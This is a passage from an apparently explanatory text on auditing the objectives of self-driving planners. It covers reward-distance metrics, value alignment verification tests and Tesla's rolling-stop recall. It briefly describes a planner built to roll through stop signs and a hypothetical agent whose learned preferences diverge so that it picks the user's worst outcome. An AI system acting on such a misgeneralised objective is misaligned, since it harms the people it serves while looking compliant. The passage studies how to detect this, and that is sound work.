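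Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) argue in *STARC* that EPIC guarantees too little and treats some equivalent rewards as different. In the earlier crossing example, a penalty of 4 that applies only if a pedestrian steps out, which happens half the time, leads to the same driving as a penalty of 2 that applies whether or not one does. STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) removes such differences as well as potential shaping, rescales both rewards to the same size, and measures the distance between the results. This distance gives both an upper and a lower bound on the worst-case loss from optimising one reward instead of the other. Skalse and Abate used this kind of distance to measure the effect of wrong assumptions.

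STARC needs the probability of each outcome, and its result holds only for those probabilities. EPIC does not use them, so it is better suited to predicting behaviour somewhere new. However, *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that EPIC evaluates a learned reward on steps unlike its training data, where a neural network's output may be inaccurate.

Researchers who audited language models in 2025 and 2026 similarly inferred the objective a model was trained on and checked it against the known reward. For a driving planner with a written cost function, a distance measure can quickly show which of several inferred objectives is closest to the code. It does not show which trade-off is wrong, so a regulator who has to demand a specific change still needs the exchange rates between the objective's terms.

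### A driving test for objectives

A tester who only wants to know whether a planner's objective is acceptable may not need to infer its weights. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Value Alignment Verification*, propose a kind of driving test, a short list of questions that any robot can take. They call a robot aligned to within $\epsilon$ if, in every state $x$,

$$V^*(x)-V^{\pi}(x)\le\epsilon$$

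where $V^*$ is the highest total reward anyone could expect from that state under the tester's reward function, and $V^\pi$ is the total that the robot's policy would earn. Exact alignment means that $\epsilon$ is zero.

The exact test assumes that the tester knows their own weights on a set of features, and that the robot maximises a weighted sum of the same features. It also assumes that the robot can answer questions about its objective, for example by ranking two trajectories.

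1. In each situation, find the best option under the tester's weights, and pair it with every worse option.
2. For each pair, subtract the features of one option from those of the other. This gives an inequality that the robot's weights must satisfy.
3. Remove every inequality that follows from the others. The remaining ones are the questions.

Suppose the tester of a driving planner puts a weight of 0.8 on delay and 1 on closeness. When trajectories A, B and C are all available, B is best. If a parked van rules out B, waiting (C) is better than passing at once (A).

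| The planner must rank | Condition on its weights |
|---|---|
| B above A | $w_{\text{delay}}<2w_{\text{close}}$ |
| B above C | $w_{\text{close}}<2w_{\text{delay}}$ |
| C above A | $w_{\text{delay}}<w_{\text{close}}$ |

The second and third conditions together imply the first, so two questions are enough. Any planner that answers both correctly has a ratio of delay weight to closeness weight between 0.5 and 1, and makes the same choices as the tester in both scenes. A planner with weights of zero fails because the inequalities are strict. Brown and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, if a robot passes, every policy that is optimal for it is also optimal for the tester. The guarantee covers only the environment the test was built for.

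Developers could give such a test to a planner that scores candidates by having it score both trajectories in each pair. If a log includes the candidate set, they can also use it to answer some of the questions, because the planner ranked the trajectory it chose above those it rejected. Actions alone don't reliably show how a robot ranks its options, since a robot that acts correctly once may do something else the next time it is in the same state. A deterministic planner will repeat its actions in the states that the tester tried, but the tester still can't be sure what it will do in others.

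Checking a robot's objective can take much less testing than inferring it. If the tester could build any environment, two would be enough to check the objective to within a chosen tolerance, whereas Amin and Singh's method for inferring rewards needs more experiments as the number of states grows. Suppose a state is worth 0.6 to the tester, on a scale from 0 for the worst state to 1 for the best, and the tolerance is 0.05. In the first environment, the robot can stay in that state or take a gamble with a 55% chance of the best state and a 45% chance of the worst. In the second, the chance of the best state is 65%. An acceptable robot stays in the first environment and gambles in the second. The tester can include every state in the same two environments.

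Brown and colleagues also tried a version for testers who cannot write down their weights. In a driving simulator, a simulated person compared pairs of trajectories. An algorithm used the answers to estimate the person's weights, dropped questions where the two trajectories were almost equally good, and removed redundant ones. The best tests classified every robot correctly, and one of them used only six of the 100 questions the person had answered.

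This result is less impressive than it sounds because the "robots" were randomly generated sets of weights, which fitted the linear model perfectly. Brown and colleagues counted a robot as aligned if it agreed with the person's true weights on a pool of over 1,000 similar questions. The six questions therefore predicted the answers to a longer questionnaire rather than how a car would drive.

In a pilot study using the researchers' own preferences, accuracy peaked at 72%. They judged whether each set of weights was aligned from one trajectory it produced, and acknowledge that this could miss bad behaviour elsewhere. Some questions can also be too strict, because they compare two trajectories that a good driver would never choose. A planner could rank those two in the wrong order, fail the test, and still drive exactly as the tester wants.

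### Tesla's rolling stops

A planner can do what its engineers intended and still break the law. In January 2022 Tesla recalled 53,822 vehicles because its Full Self-Driving (Beta) software could drive through an all-way stop, an intersection with a stop sign on every road, without stopping. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2022), submitted to NHTSA, explains that the "rolling stop" function "is designed to allow" this. The car rolled through at up to 5.6 mph (9 km/h) if the function was enabled in the settings, the software detected no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists, visibility was sufficient, and no road at the intersection had a speed limit above 30 mph; otherwise, the car stopped.

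On this account, the encoded and revealed objectives agreed. The encoded objective conflicted with the law, which, as Hill (2022) notes, requires a complete stop at a stop sign. NHTSA (2022) gave the increased crash risk as the reason for the recall, though Tesla knew of no collisions or injuries related to the function.

It is harder to say whether the function also conflicted with Tesla's stated objective. According to Insurance Journal (2022), chief executive Elon Musk wrote on Twitter that "there were no safety issues". In its letter to owners, *Important Safety Recall*, Tesla said it had decided that a safety defect existed. An analyst would have to specify which statement the encoded objective is supposed to match.

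A log could have revealed the function without Tesla's explanation. At 5.6 mph, or 2.5 metres per second, stopping completely and speeding up again at 2 m/s² adds about 1.25 seconds. The car rolls through an empty intersection of 30 mph roads, which implies that running the stop sign carries a smaller penalty than 1.25 seconds of delay. It stops at an equally empty intersection where one road has a limit of 35 mph, which implies a larger penalty. No single weight on stopping fits both choices. An analyst who sorted the stops by speed limit would find that the behaviour changes above 30 mph, which suggests a written rule. The log would also need to record the driver's setting, because a car with the function switched off would always stop.

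Logs would also have shown what the recall report leaves out, such as how many rolling stops the cars made and whether they ever rolled through when a pedestrian was present but undetected. After the recall, new logs could have shown whether disabling the function ended the behaviour. In February 2023, Tesla recalled 362,758 vehicles with the same beta software, and Fortune (2023) reports that the notice again gave failing to come to a complete stop as an example. The second case may have had a different cause. If a written rule no longer allowed rolling stops, analysts would have to examine the planner's learned behaviour or what the software perceived.

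### Whether counting violations is enough

An observer at a quiet intersection could have discovered the rolling stops by counting them. Counting violations requires no features, candidate set or assumption about how the planner chooses, and a count is easy to explain in court. A count can also put an upper bound on the violation rate. If a car stops completely at 300 all-way stops in a row, its violation rate at similar intersections is below 1% with 95% confidence.

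Counting how often the car obeys and breaks a rule is enough to check a claim such as "the car always stops at stop signs", provided that the rule is clear, observers can recognise violations, and future driving will resemble the driving they observed. If an analyst infers a heavy weight on stopping for a car that keeps rolling through stop signs, the counts will show that the inference is wrong.

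Rates per mile are less reliable. California requires companies to report collisions as well as disengagements, in which the automated system switches off or a safety driver takes over. Knox and colleagues point out that counting miles per disengagement ignores how difficult the driving was, which software was running, and how bad the outcome would have been. Cautious safety drivers also make a car look worse on disengagements and better on collisions.

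A count of violations does not explain why they happened, which was the difficulty in the Brussels speed limit and Waymo school bus cases. It also does not predict what a planner will do in a conflict it has not yet faced. Gleave and colleagues describe a user who prefers outcome A to B and B to C, and an agent that has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. While A is available, the agent chooses it and the count of bad choices stays at zero. If A becomes unavailable, the agent chooses C, the user's worst outcome.

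Suppose a company wants to move its cars from a city with wide streets to one with narrow streets. In the first city, a car behind a cyclist can usually pass with full clearance after waiting one second. The cars have done this 1,000 times and never passed too closely, so engineers would estimate from this record that fewer than three passes per thousand are too close. In the second city, the wait is usually ten seconds. If re-simulation has shown that the planner gives up a metre of clearance once doing so saves more than a threshold somewhere between 1.6 and 2.4 seconds, the engineers should expect it to pass too closely almost every time. This holds even if the planner looks only four seconds ahead, because four seconds of delay is still above the threshold.

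The first city's log alone could not support this prediction. It shows only that the planner does not give up a metre to save one second, and a planner willing to wait a minute to keep that metre would behave the same way. Inferred weights are more informative than a count only when the evidence includes conflicts severe enough to change the planner's choice.

The prediction also assumes that no safety filter forbids close passes. The company can check this with a dummy cyclist on a narrow test track before it moves any cars. If the car waits the full ten seconds, the planner probably has a fixed limit that the inferred weights do not capture.
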